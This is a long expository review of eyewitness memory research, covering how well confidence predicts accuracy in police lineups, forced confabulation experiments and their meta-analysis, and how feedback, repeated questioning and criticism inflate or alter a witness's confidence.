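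This also suggests why a confident identification can be accurate even after a poor view or a long delay. A faded memory produces fewer strong matches, and witnesses lower their confidence accordingly. In several experiments, confident picks remained about as accurate despite delays of up to nine months, divided attention or the sight of a weapon. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* (Lin, Strube and Roediger, 2019) likewise found that confident picks stayed highly accurate across various delays. Distance may be an exception. In one study, confident recognition was only about 70% accurate at the longest distances, although participants judged single faces, not lineups.

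### The five pristine conditions

The figure of 97% applies to what Wixted and Wells call pristine procedures, which meet five conditions.

1. The lineup contains only one suspect. If everyone in it is a suspect, a witness who guesses always lands on one, as in a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer. The first set of photographs that Thompson saw was of this kind.
2. The suspect does not stand out. If the witness described a man with a moustache and only the suspect has one, the witness can find him without remembering his face. Researchers check for this by giving the description to people who never saw the crime. In a fair six-person lineup, these "mock witnesses" pick the suspect about one time in six.
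3. An officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there. Otherwise the witness may feel that rejecting the lineup is a failure, which is a form of pressure to answer. A remark such as "We got the guy" before the lineup can largely cancel the warning.
4. The officer who runs the lineup does not know which person is the suspect, and so cannot steer the witness or react to the choice. Researchers call this a double-blind lineup.
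5. The officer records the witness's confidence at once, before anyone can influence it.

The second condition is harder to meet when police find a suspect through a sketch or security camera footage, because he will then resemble the culprit even if he is innocent. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault after police found him with the help of a sketch based on the victim's memory. In such a case, fillers who fit only the victim's verbal description give an innocent suspect little protection, so they have to resemble the sketch as well.

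There is strong evidence that unfair lineups produce confident errors. In a 2015 experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, the most confident identifications of the suspect were right 100% of the time in fair lineups and 80% in biased ones. When another group of researchers used a slightly retouched photograph of the culprit as the "innocent suspect", the most confident picks were right only about 70% of the time. But Colloff and colleagues found that even in fair lineups, confident picks were only about 86% accurate, for no obvious reason. Wixted and Wells acknowledge that researchers have not studied in detail how violating the other conditions affects confident picks.

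### Real witnesses in Houston

Witnesses in laboratory studies know that their choice won't send anyone to prison. In *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016) studied 348 double-blind, six-person lineups that the Houston police showed to witnesses of real robberies in 2013. The witnesses did not know the suspect before the crime. They picked the suspect 114 times, picked a filler 104 times and rejected the lineup 130 times. Those who picked someone rated their confidence as high, medium or low.

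The researchers did not know which suspects were guilty, so they used the fillers to estimate how often witnesses picked innocent suspects. In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so witnesses should pick him about as often as they pick any one filler. Houston's witnesses picked 72 suspects and 17 fillers with high confidence. Each lineup had five fillers, so innocent suspects should account for about 17/5, or roughly three, of the 72. By this estimate, about 96% of the suspects picked with high confidence were guilty.

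Wixted and colleagues also used a more explicit model. It assumes that a witness who sees a lineup with the culprit recognizes him with probability p. A witness who does not recognize anyone guesses with probability g, and the guess is equally likely to land on each of the six people. If n lineups contain the culprit and n do not, S is the number of suspect picks and F the number of filler picks, then

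p = (5S − F) / 5n

g = 6F / (10n − 5S + F)

With n = 174, S = 114 and F = 104, p is 0.54 and g is 0.49. Guessing witnesses would have picked an innocent suspect in about 14 of the lineups without the culprit (174 × 0.49 ÷ 6). The other 100 of the 114 suspect picks, or 88%, would have been right. The same calculation for each level of confidence gives 97% right at high confidence, 87% at medium and 64% at low.

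The assumption that half the lineups contained the culprit matters little for the confident picks. Even if every filler pick came from a lineup without the culprit, only about three of the 72 would be innocent if the lineups were fair. The assumption that the lineups were fair matters more. If innocent suspects attracted three times as many confident picks as the average filler, about ten of the 72 could be innocent, and accuracy could be as low as 86%. The researchers tested 30 of the lineups on mock witnesses, who picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the ideal 17%. But that is an average, so the suspect may have stood out in some lineups and been easy to overlook in others.

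Other evidence in the case files supports this. The investigating officers reported independent evidence of guilt for 85% of the suspects whom witnesses picked, compared with 52% of the suspects in lineups that witnesses rejected. Among the picked suspects, the share with such evidence also rose with the witness's confidence, though the trend was statistically weak.

A second model, based on signal detection theory, put accuracy at about 97% for high confidence and near 50% for low confidence. It also estimated that only 35% of the lineups contained the culprit. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects are in police lineups*, the researchers first tested the model on laboratory data that didn't identify which lineups contained the culprit, and it correctly estimated that 50% did. Even so, in *Estimating the proportion of guilty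 suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, Cohen, Starns and colleagues consider it an open question how well laboratory findings apply to police lineups.

### How many lineups contain the culprit

The share of lineups that contain the culprit is their base rate. It is usually 50% in experiments, and the accuracy of a pick depends on it. Suppose that witnesses confidently pick the suspect in 30% of lineups with the culprit and in 1% of lineups without. If b is the base rate, the probability that a confidently picked suspect is guilty is

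0.30b / (0.30b + 0.01(1 − b))

Suppose also that witnesses hesitantly pick the suspect in 10% of lineups with the culprit and 5% of lineups without the culprit. The results for 1,000 lineups are as follows.

| Lineups with the culprit | Confident picks, guilty | Confident picks, innocent | Accuracy of confident picks | Accuracy of hesitant picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 5 | 97% | 67% |
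| 350 | 105 | 6.5 | 94% | 52% |
| 100 | 30 | 9 | 77% | 18% |

The witnesses are equally good in every row, but the proportion of innocent suspects the police show them changes. When one lineup in ten contains the culprit, nearly a quarter of the confidently picked suspects are innocent, although witnesses make a confident error in only 1% of the lineups without the culprit.

Police can raise the base rate by requiring some evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup, but many do not. In a national survey, more than a third of US crime investigators believed they needed no such evidence. Behrman and Richards examined 306 lineups in Northern California in which the witness had picked someone, and found no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of cases and minimal evidence in another 30%.

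The proportion of innocent people can change again before trial, because most guilty defendants plead guilty. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 suspects whom witnesses identified with high confidence, 2% of them wrongly. If all 200 innocent suspects go to trial but only 3% of the 9,800 guilty ones do, the courts will try 200 innocent people and 294 guilty ones. About 40% of the confident identifications at trial would then be wrong, compared with 2% at the lineup. Under other assumptions about pleas and prosecutions, they calculate that 96% of the confident identifications at trial would be right. The lineup accuracy that an expert quotes to a jury can therefore differ from the probability that the defendant is guilty.

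### Does the lineup have to be pristine?

Loftus and Greenspan's *If I'm Certain, Is It True?* (2017) is one of several responses published alongside Wixted and Wells's review. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, it reported that US police commonly follow some of the pristine conditions but not others. Many real identifications therefore fall outside the conditions that produced the 97%.

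Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, warned against concluding that confidence is worthless when a lineup procedure is flawed. Wixted and Wells had said that a pristine procedure is enough to make confidence informative, but not that it is required. Even in unfair lineups, confident witnesses were right more often than hesitant ones. Mickes and colleagues feared that jurors told to ignore confidence after any lapse in procedure would disregard the more useful evidence and focus on the less useful.

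In one experiment, suspect picks were 93% accurate whether or not witnesses heard that the culprit might be absent. But the researchers did not collect confidence ratings in those conditions, so the result can't show whether the warning prevents confident errors. In an experiment by Clark and colleagues that tested pressure more directly, the person running the lineup steered witnesses towards the suspect. Witnesses who picked an innocent suspect after steering were less confident than those who did so without it, while witnesses who picked the guilty suspect were about equally confident either way. The steering seems to have persuaded some witnesses to make a pick they still doubted.

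Garrioch and Brimacombe found the opposite effect on confidence when the influence came after the witness's choice. They led some lineup administrators to believe a particular person was the culprit. Witnesses who chose that person were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no such belief, and videotapes showed the administrators had behaved differently after the choice. All the administrators believed they had given no feedback. These are only two experiments, but they fit the distinction between pressure that produces more answers and pressure that makes people more confident in their answers.

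Both sides can be right about unfair lineups because they emphasize different properties of confidence. Confidence still provides discrimination, meaning that a confident pick is more likely to be correct than a hesitant one, but the accuracy of witnesses who say "I'm certain" falls. A juror who assumes they are right 97% of the time when the true figure is 70% will badly underestimate the risk of convicting an innocent person.

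Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, objected to the claim by Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, in *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, that no witness in the DNA exoneration cases was both mistaken and highly confident at the first test. That claim relied on Garrett's study of the first 250 DNA exonerations. He had obtained trial records for 161 cases with mistaken eyewitnesses. In 34 of them, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. In 64, a witness had first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15, a witness claimed never to have seen the culprit's face. Altogether, 91 of the 161 cases (57%) had at least one of these problems.

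The records show warning signs in most of the 161 cases, but not how confident the witnesses were in the other 70. Police seldom wrote down initial confidence at the time, and only four cases have a complete recording of the identification procedure. Witnesses' later memories of how sure they had been are also unreliable. The exonerations support taking early doubt seriously, but they can't show that early certainty was rare among mistaken witnesses.

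Berkowitz and colleagues also argued that a witness's memory can go wrong before the first lineup. A shopkeeper who sees a suspect's photograph in a newspaper may later pick him with complete confidence because of the photograph. In 46% of 703 exonerations involving mistaken witnesses in a national registry, the defendant first became a suspect because of an eyewitness's memory, such as a description or a chance sighting in the street. Witnesses also differ in how well their confidence predicts accuracy. In one line of research, people who are poor at recognizing faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident.

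Wixted, Mickes and two colleagues published a reply in the same journal. Wixted and Wells had already addressed part of the objection by comparing memory with DNA, which also becomes unreliable if someone contaminates the sample. On this view, the remedy is to test memory early and properly rather than dismiss it. This is a good argument for better procedures, but it is less help to a juror who has to judge one identification and may not know what the witness saw or heard before the lineup. Wixted and Wells say that nobody has found a workable way to prevent suggestions before the lineup begins.

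### Why recall is different

None of these accuracy figures applies to a witness who describes what happened. If a witness says the getaway car was blue, there are no fillers to draw wrong answers, so the listener hears every confident error. But a witness describing an event has more ways to express doubt. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) note that people can show how much they know by answering vaguely or precisely, or by saying they don't know. These signals disappear if an interviewer insists on an exact answer.

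*Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?* (Noble, Lane and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy in recall. The researchers showed 300 British adults a video, almost seven minutes long, of a woman having a seizure that was not caused by epilepsy. Doctors often rely on witnesses to tell such seizures from epileptic ones. The participants answered 15 questions, and the researchers compared their answers with those of five neurologists. Participants tested soon after the video got an average of 67% right, compared with 59% for those tested after two weeks and 53% for those tested after seven.

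At these later tests, participants also rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 9. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 at two weeks and 0.33 at seven. Noble and colleagues concluded that doctors should not treat a witness's confidence as a sign of reliability.

That advice is reasonable for a general impression of confidence formed weeks after the event, but the study doesn't show that confidence in recall is always uninformative. Each participant gave a single confidence rating for all 15 answers, so the correlations show only whether more confident people were better witnesses overall. They also have the problem that Juslin and colleagues identified. The ratings varied more at seven weeks than at two, which may partly explain why the correlation was higher at seven weeks.

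Koriat and Goldsmith's students, who rated each answer separately, were much better at telling which of their ordinary answers to trust. A doctor asking a witness about a seizure might need separate ratings too. Immediately after the video, 85% of participants correctly reported that the woman's eyes had been closed, a useful clue to the type of seizure, but after seven weeks only 41% did. The doctor could not tell from an overall rating of 5 out of 9 whether the witness had remembered that particular answer or guessed it.

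## Experiments in which people must answer questions they cannot answer

Experimenters can separate guesses from memories by asking about things the witness never saw. Any answer to such a question is made up, so the experimenters can count the confabulations. They can also test the same people later to see how many of the made-up answers have turned into memories.

### Answering nonsense and offering opinions

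Hughes and Grieve (1980) asked children nonsensical questions. According to *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001), the children tried to answer them without asking for clarification or showing any uncertainty. In *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?* (2000), the same researchers examined whether the form of the question mattered. They asked 5- to 8-year-olds sensible and nonsensical questions, half of which needed only a yes or no. Waterman (2024) recalls in *From the archive* that children tended to pick yes or no when a question called for it, but were much less likely to answer open questions such as "What do feet have for breakfast?"

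A child can answer a yes/no question without inventing anything, and "no" is arguably a true answer to "Is a jumper angrier than a tree?" The studies are therefore weak evidence that children confabulate, but they show that a child may answer "yes" or "no" without understanding the question or knowing the answer.

Adults also answer when they have little information, especially if they feel they should have an opinion. In *Antecedents of bullshitting* (2018), Petrocelli studied bullshitting, by which he means communicating with little or no regard for evidence or truth. Jarrett (2018) describes the experiments for the British Psychological Society. Nearly 600 people read online that a man called Jim had withdrawn from a city council election, and Petrocelli invited them to list five possible reasons. Half had first read 13 facts about Jim. Petrocelli also told half of the participants that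 they did not have to give any reasons, and the other half that judges who knew Jim extremely well would score their answers. Participants then rated how concerned they had been with evidence and established knowledge when they wrote their reasons.

People reported bullshitting more if they knew nothing about Jim, felt obliged to answer, or did not expect a knowledgeable audience. The obligation mattered more than the audience. People who knew nothing about Jim but felt obliged to answer reported bullshitting a lot even when they expected experts to read their answers. One sentence in Petrocelli's abstract seems to say that weak expectations to have an opinion increase bullshitting, but the paper's highlights say the opposite. So does a passage quoted by the journalism institute Poynter (2018), in which obligation is called the "more potent influence".

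In a second experiment, people defended their views on affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They admitted to less bullshitting when they expected a sociology professor who disagreed with them to read their arguments than when they thought the professor agreed with them or when they had heard nothing about a professor.

As Jarrett points out, Petrocelli had no objective measure of bullshitting. The first experiment also invited speculation by asking for possible reasons. Participants with no facts about Jim could hardly have based their answers on any. The self-ratings still show that people can recognize, at least when asked, that they have been answering without evidence.

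### Making witnesses invent details

Ackil and Zaragoza introduced the standard experiment on forced confabulation in 1998. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) describes it and reviews the research that followed. Children aged 6 to 10 and college students watched nine minutes of the film *Looking for Miracles*. An interviewer then asked them about the film, including some details it did not contain. Some participants had to answer every question, guessing when in doubt, while the others were told to answer only when certain. Later, all the participants took a source memory test, which asked whether they remembered discussing a detail in the interview and whether they remembered seeing it in the film.

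After being made to guess, people later remembered seeing some of the things they had invented. The college students made fewer of these errors than the children.

*Interviewing Witnesses*, the study with the question about where a man was bleeding, shows more clearly that participants invented answers because they were required to answer. None of those who were free to decline answered the questions about false events. Those who had to answer resisted 42% of the time before they gave in.

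A week later, the participants claimed to have seen 26% of the invented details that the interviewer had answered with a neutral "O.K." and 38% of those the interviewer had confirmed as correct. The base rate for such false claims was 8%. Most of the invented details did not become false memories, even after the interviewer had confirmed them.

One to two months after the interview, people who described the film in their own words were also more likely to mention an invented detail if it had been confirmed. This matters in police work because a detective who hears a detail in a witness's free account has no reason to suspect that it began as an answer to an insistent question.

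### How large the effect is

Riesthuis and colleagues searched for every study that used this method and found 19. They could obtain sufficient data from only 12, with 1,387 participants and 25 separate comparisons. To combine the results, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = (mean of forced group − mean of comparison group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

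The means here are the average numbers of false details or events that people reported at the final test.

| Comparison | Number of effect sizes | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 25 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| Forced answers against controls | 16 | 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.20 |
| Forced answers against voluntary answers | 9 | −0.36 | −0.60 to −0.12 |
| Within the same people | 7 | 1.12 | 0.55 to 1.70 |
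| Between groups of people | 18 | 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.70 |

A g of 0.61 means a randomly chosen person from the forced group has about a 67% chance of reporting more false details than one from the comparison group. But the studies differed so much that this average is a poor guide to any one of them. Riesthuis and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.84 to 2.05, which includes a large effect in the opposite direction.

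Much of this variation comes from the choice of comparison. The within-person studies compared details that people had invented in the interview with false details that first came up at the final test. The invented details differed from the others in two ways, because participants had both heard a question about them and made up an answer. The question alone may plant false information. Someone who hears "What was the logo on the perpetrator's shirt?" may later remember that the shirt had a logo, even if they never named one.

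Data from two studies support this suspicion. Otgaar and colleagues (2014) and Shapiro and Purdy (2005) included control groups that did not have to guess. Riesthuis and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people in these groups answered unanswerable questions more often when they had heard the questions before. Some of the forced confabulation effect may therefore be the older misinformation effect, in which false information that people receive after an event enters their memory of it.

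Comparing groups who hear the same questions avoids this problem. The average effect in these comparisons was only 0.32, too uncertain to rule out zero. But nine of the 18 comparisons set forced answers against voluntary ones, and these produced the negative average of −0.36. The other nine used proper control groups and must have averaged more than 0.32. The size of the effect of forcing alone is uncertain, but the evidence does not show that it is zero, so Riesthuis and colleagues go too far in concluding that these studies showed no sign of the effect.

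The planted-question problem does not affect the comparison between confirmed and unconfirmed inventions in *Interviewing Witnesses*. Participants had been asked about both kinds of detail and made to answer, so the difference between 38% and 26% has to come from the feedback. Riesthuis and colleagues could calculate an effect size for only one of the five experiments on confirming feedback, so they described these results in words and left them out of the table.

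The evidence on age is also thin. The average effect was 0.76 for children and 0.53 for adults, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figure for children rests on three studies, and its confidence interval just includes zero. Riesthuis and colleagues could not obtain the data from Ackil and Zaragoza's original experiment, which had found a stronger effect in children. They found no sign in their tests that researchers had left failed studies unpublished. In one test, they estimated that 89% of all such studies would find a significant result, but the confidence interval ran from 27% to 99%, so they could not rule out a good deal of selective publication.

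### Forced and voluntary inventions

The negative figure in the table, which seems to suggest that forcing people to answer protects them from false memories, comes from experiments by Pezdek and colleagues. They showed people a video of a carjacking and asked about details such as the logo on a plain shirt. Everyone was told to answer, but one group could choose "I don't know". A week later, people who had volunteered an invented answer were more likely to repeat it than people who had been forced to give one. The people who had been forced were more likely to switch to "I don't know" once they had the option.

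These experiments compare different kinds of answers. Someone who names a logo despite being free to decline probably thinks they saw it. The forced group's answers include some of this kind, but also guesses from people who would have declined if allowed. Pezdek and colleagues' comparison excluded people who declined to answer.

Suppose 100 witnesses hear the question about the logo and may decline to answer. Thirty name a logo because they think they saw one, and 15 of them repeat it a week later. Now suppose another 100 similar witnesses must answer. Thirty again think they saw a logo, and 15 of them repeat it a week later. The other 70 guess, and 14 of them come to believe their guess.

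| | Invented answers | Repeated a week later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to decline | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Forced to answer | 100 | 29 | 29% |

A forced answer is less likely to last on average, but forcing people to answer has nearly doubled the number of false memories. Both this total and the share of answers that last matter in court, because each false memory can enter someone's testimony.

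Gombos, Pezdek and Haymond (2011), in *Forced confabulation affects memory sensitivity as well as response bias*, used the carjacking video to test whether forcing people to answer changes their memory or only their willingness to answer. They asked 102 students 14 answerable questions and six unanswerable ones. On the answerable questions, the group that could decline got 28% right and 33% wrong, and said "I don't know" to the rest. The forced group got 49% right and 51% wrong. Slightly more than half of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with about one in six when Koriat and Goldsmith forced students to answer general-knowledge questions.

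An interviewer who insists on an answer can therefore learn something true if the witness saw the detail but remembers it faintly, but can get only confabulation if the witness never saw it. Gombos and colleagues call this a double-edged sword. A detective usually does not know whether the witness saw the detail, and the witness's "I don't know" is one of the few clues.

A week later, participants answered yes or no to four versions of each question, such as whether the carjacker's shoes were black, white, red or brown, and rated their confidence each time. One version contained the participant's own earlier answer. From the ratings, Gombos and colleagues calculated dₐ, a measure similar to d′ that allows the two bell curves to have different widths. For answerable questions, it measures how well people separated what they had seen from wrong alternatives. On questions first answered correctly,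 dₐ was 1.03 for participants who had been free to decline and 0.83 for those who had been required to answer. On questions first answered wrongly, it was 0.51 and 0.35, respectively.

Gombos and colleagues conclude that forcing a witness to guess can change the witness's memory, but the groups could have differed even if forcing had no effect on memory. The forced group's right answers included lucky guesses about details that people had barely noticed, while many people in the other group would have skipped those questions. Gombos and colleagues themselves say that forced answers come from weaker memories on average. To tell whether forcing damaged memory, they would have needed to compare the groups' later memory for all the questions, including skipped ones.

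For unanswerable questions, dₐ measures how strongly people favoured their own invention over other wrong answers, which is almost the opposite of what it means for answerable ones. It was 0.56 for voluntary inventions and 0.40 for forced ones, so the voluntary inventions again lasted better. The forced group also had a lower estimated criterion at this second test, which Gombos and colleagues interpret as less caution. But on the unanswerable questions, the forced group said "yes" less often both to their own inventions and to the alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

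The mistakes people later made about the answerable questions are stronger evidence that answering can affect memory. People wrongly recognized 39% of their own earlier wrong answers, but only 26% of the wrong answers that others had often given. Part of this gap may exist because they already held mistaken beliefs when they first answered.

### Pressure to remember an event from one's own life

Other studies try to implant memories of entire events. Typically, an interviewer tells participants about something that supposedly happened to them and asks them to recall it. In a meta-analysis of 30 such studies, the average effect was 1.56 when interviewers pressed people to answer and 0.90 when they used non-directive instructions, such as asking people to think about the event. The difference was statistically significant.

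These figures are not comparable with Riesthuis and colleagues' g. They measure how far the share of people who formed a false memory was from zero, using

h = 2 × arcsin(√p)

where p is that share and the angle is in radians. Solving for p turns an effect of 1.56 into about 49% of people and an effect of 0.90 into about 19%. The confidence intervals run from about 30% to 69% under pressure and from about 7% to 35% without it.

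Pressure therefore seems to have a large effect, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The five results for pressure came from 133 children under 13, while the researchers classed none of the groups behind the four results for non-directive instructions as under 13. Age may not explain much of the gap, since average effects for children and adults were similar across the whole meta-analysis. The results under pressure also ranged from about 14% to 81%, so their average depends heavily on which few studies exist.

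The other weakness is that "pressure to answer" in these studies included more than a demand for an answer. Interviewers urged people to remember by saying that parents, friends or others remembered the event or had already described it. This gives the person evidence that the event happened, as well as a reason to avoid saying "I don't remember". Guided imagery, in which the interviewer leads people to imagine the event as if it were real, had an effect of 1.45, which was not reliably different from that of pressure. Pezdek and colleagues found in 2009 that people were more likely to repeat invented details if someone else had supplied them than if they had invented them themselves. An interviewer who suggests an answer can probably do more damage than one who only insists on getting one.

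### How a guess comes to seem like a memory

The usual explanation for forced confabulation is that people forget where their answer came from. According to the source monitoring framework, which Johnson and colleagues set out in 1993, people judge whether they saw something or imagined it from the qualities of the memory, because memories are not labelled with their source. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, feelings and surroundings than memories of imagined ones, which tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them.

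A witness forced to invent an answer about where a man was bleeding may have to picture him with blood on his knee. The picture gives the invented answer some of the qualities of a real memory. At first, the witness can also remember having to make it up. If that memory fades sooner than the picture, the witness is left with an image of a bleeding knee and no obvious reason to doubt it.

*Interviewing Witnesses* reports another result that fits this account. People who voiced doubt about an invention during the interview were less likely to form a false memory of it if the feedback was neutral, but not if it was confirming. A plausible explanation is that remembering their objection helps people recognize a guess later, unless the interviewer has given them a reason to think the guess was right. Hanba and Zaragoza found in 2007 that, when interviewed again, people whose inventions had been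 confirmed repeated them more often, more quickly and with less doubt. Confirmation also makes witnesses more confident in their choice when they pick someone from a lineup.

People might instead repeat an invention because they trust the interviewer or want to be consistent. That could explain some of the results, but it fits less well with experiments in which researchers warned participants before the final test. In two later experiments, people had to invent an event that explained something they had seen. Confirming feedback made them more likely to include the invented event in their own account a week later, even if they were told beforehand that the interview was misleading.

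The strongest evidence that belief develops over time comes from Chrobak and Zaragoza's 2008 experiments, in which people had to invent whole events. Participants saw a camp counsellor stand up to make an announcement, lose her balance and fall, knocking food off a table. An interviewer then told them, falsely, that someone had played a prank on her, and required them to say what the prank was, who had done it and how. This took much more invention than naming a part of the body, and the participants resisted vehemently.

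After a week, forced confabulation had little reliable effect. Among participants warned that some questions were about things not in the video, those who had invented a prank were not significantly more likely than the control group to claim they had seen one. After eight weeks, participants asked to recall the video freely described their invented events nearly half the time. Some had correctly and publicly rejected the same events at the one-week test.

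The two tests differed in format as well as timing, as the first used recognition and the second free recall. But in 2013 Chrobak and Zaragoza found false memories of invented events after six weeks with both formats, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also proposed that an invention is more likely to last in memory if it explains something the person really saw. A prank gives a reason for the counsellor's fall, so remembering the fall may bring the prank to mind. Riesthuis and colleagues found no general effect of delay across the studies they combined, but most of those studies tested people after seven days and only one tested them after eight weeks.

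People who volunteer a false detail may believe it from the start. Those who give one only because they have to usually know they are guessing, as their resistance shows, but they may come to believe it later. By then, they may be unable to say which details began as guesses. An interviewer who writes down "I didn't see that" along with the answer that follows keeps a record that the answer began as a guess.

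## How feedback, repetition and challenge change a witness's confidence

An invented answer is more likely to become a false memory when an interviewer confirms it. A similar remark after a lineup changes how sure witnesses remember being when they made their choice. Wells and Bradfield showed this in 1998 with 352 people who watched a security video and tried to pick out the gunman from a set of photographs. The gunman was not in the set, but all 352 picked someone. The researchers told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect", told others that the suspect was a different person in the set, and gave the rest no feedback.

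They then asked how certain the witnesses had been when they made their choice, how good their view of the gunman had been and how much attention they had paid. The feedback came too late to affect any of these. But witnesses who were told they were right remembered being more certain, having a better view and paying closer attention than witnesses who got no feedback.

### Feedback after a lineup

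Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014) combined 20 published studies of this effect, with about 7,000 participants. The National Academies' slide set *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* gives the average effects of confirming feedback as Cohen's d, which, like Hedges' g, is measured in standard deviations.

| Question to the witness | Effect of confirming feedback (d) |
|---|---|
| How certain were you that you identified the gunman? | 0.98 |
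| How willing would you be to testify? | 0.98 |
| How good a basis did you have for an identification? | 0.90 |
| How easy was it to identify him? | 0.86 |
| How good was your view? | 0.58 |
| How closely were you paying attention? | 0.48 |

A d of 0.98 means that a randomly chosen witness who heard the confirmation has about a 76% chance of remembering more certainty than one who heard nothing. Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, reports from the same meta-analysis that 29% of mistaken witnesses who received confirming feedback said they had been at least 80% confident, compared with 6% of those who received no feedback. Feedback did not reliably change witnesses' estimates of how far away the culprit was or how long he was in view.

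These effects are a problem for American courts. Under two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s, judges consider how certain a witness is, how good a view they had and how much attention they paid when deciding whether an identification is reliable despite a suggestive procedure. A police officer's remark can inflate what the witness reports about all three, so the suggestive procedure can itself make the identification seem reliable.

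Confirming feedback also raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones, which makes confidence a worse guide to accuracy. In a 2014 experiment by Smalarz and Wells, people watched videotaped testimony and judged whether each witness had picked the right person. When witnesses had received no feedback, viewers believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones. When witnesses had received confirming feedback, viewers believed about 63% of both groups.

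Smalarz did not find this loss of discrimination in the 2015 experiment. Feedback seems to have had no effect on witnesses who went straight from the lineup to a long interview. Smalarz suggests that the interview's detailed questions may have made them rely more on their memory of the event and less on the feedback.

Feedback can also affect a witness's confidence long after the choice. Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, showed 253 students a one-minute video of a man dropping an object down an air shaft. The experimenter then said that the man had planted a bomb and asked them to identify him from six photographs, none of which showed him. If a student was reluctant to choose, the experimenter said, "Just try to pick out the person as best you can." Some of the choices were therefore probably guesses made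 under pressure.

Students who received no feedback remembered being 37% certain on average if the researchers asked at once and 44% certain if they asked two days later. Confirming feedback raised these averages to 64% and 76%. When both the feedback and the questions came two days after the lineup, the average was 71%. Only 2% of students without feedback said they had been at least 90% certain, compared with 23% of those who were told they were right. The delay made no significant difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one.

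Telling witnesses that they were wrong has less effect than telling them they were right. It lowered how certain they remembered being in the 1998 experiments but made no significant difference in 2003. Douglass and Steblay (2006) combined 20 experimental tests in *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* and found smaller effects for this kind of feedback than for confirmation. Wells and colleagues suggest that people may more readily revise their memories to fit welcome news.

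Feedback affects real witnesses too. Wright and Skagerberg (2007), in *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, questioned 134 witnesses to real crimes at a police identification suite in the United Kingdom. Witnesses who had picked the suspect and those who had picked a filler gave reliably different answers to several questions about their memory before they learned which they had picked. Learning the result then changed their answers. Because these were real investigations, the feedback had to be true and could not be randomly assigned, as it was in the laboratory experiments. But the study shows that the effect is not limited to students who know their choice has no consequences.

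Double-blind lineups prevent immediate feedback, but Smalarz cites a national survey published in 2013 in which only 31% of US police agencies used them. Even after a double-blind lineup, a witness who hears that the suspect has been charged can infer that the police agreed with the choice.

### Asking the same question again

Repeated questioning can make witnesses more confident even without feedback. Shaw and McClure (1996), in *Repeated Postevent Questioning Can Lead to Elevated Levels of Eyewitness Confidence*, staged an interruption in a college classroom and then questioned the students who had seen it. In one experiment, 57 students answered questions five times over five weeks. In another, 79 students answered questions three times over five days. The last session mixed questions they had answered before with new ones. The students were more confident in their answers to the repeated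 questions, but no more accurate.

The same students answered both kinds of question on the same day, so neither the passage of time nor differences between people can explain the result. The students were already overconfident, so the added confidence made their calibration worse.

Repetition can improve memory as well as raise confidence. Odinot, Wolters and Lavender (2008), in *Repeated partial eyewitness questioning causes confidence inflation but not retrieval-induced forgetting*, showed students a 20-minute television programme and tested them five weeks later. Half the students had already answered 15 of the 30 questions twice. On average, these students gave 22.5 correct details in response to the practised questions and 15.7 in response to the others. They were also more confident in their answers to the practised questions, whether right or wrong. Repeated questioning may therefore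 preserve true details, but the witness will also state errors with more confidence.

Not every experiment finds this increase. In *Repeated suggestive questioning, accuracy, confidence and consistency in eyewitness event memory*, Odinot, Wolters and van Giezen tested students up to three times over five weeks and found no general rise in confidence. They point out that most evidence for such a rise came from recognition tests, while several earlier experiments in which people recalled answers in their own words had found no rise. But the students in the other Odinot study also answered in their own words, and they were more confident on questions they had practised.

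The timing of the confidence ratings might explain part of the conflict. The study that found higher confidence collected ratings only at the last test, because people may remember earlier ratings and try to be consistent. The study that found no general rise collected them at every test. Timing can't explain all of the conflict, because Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, collected ratings both times and still found that repetition increased confidence in incorrect memories.

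Repeating a misleading question carries a further risk because the witness practises a false answer. In a 2000 study, Blagrove and Akehurst questioned participants twice, and the participants' confidence in the answers suggested by misleading questions rose significantly.

### Criticism and cross-examination

Challenging an answer tends to make people less sure of it and may make them abandon it. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson published a test of this in 1984, now known as the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale. An interviewer reads out a short story about a robbery, asks the person to recall it, and then asks 20 questions, 15 of which suggest something that is not in the story. The yield score is the number of those 15 suggestions the person accepts.

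The interviewer then firmly tells everyone, however well they did, that they have made a number of errors and must answer all the questions again, more accurately. The shift score is the number of the 20 answers that change.

Yield measures the effect of pressure within a question, and shift measures the effect of a challenge after the answer. A person may reject every suggestion but change answers when criticized, which gives a low yield and a high shift. Neither score measures confidence, so someone who changes an answer only to satisfy the interviewer gets the same shift score as someone who now believes the new answer.

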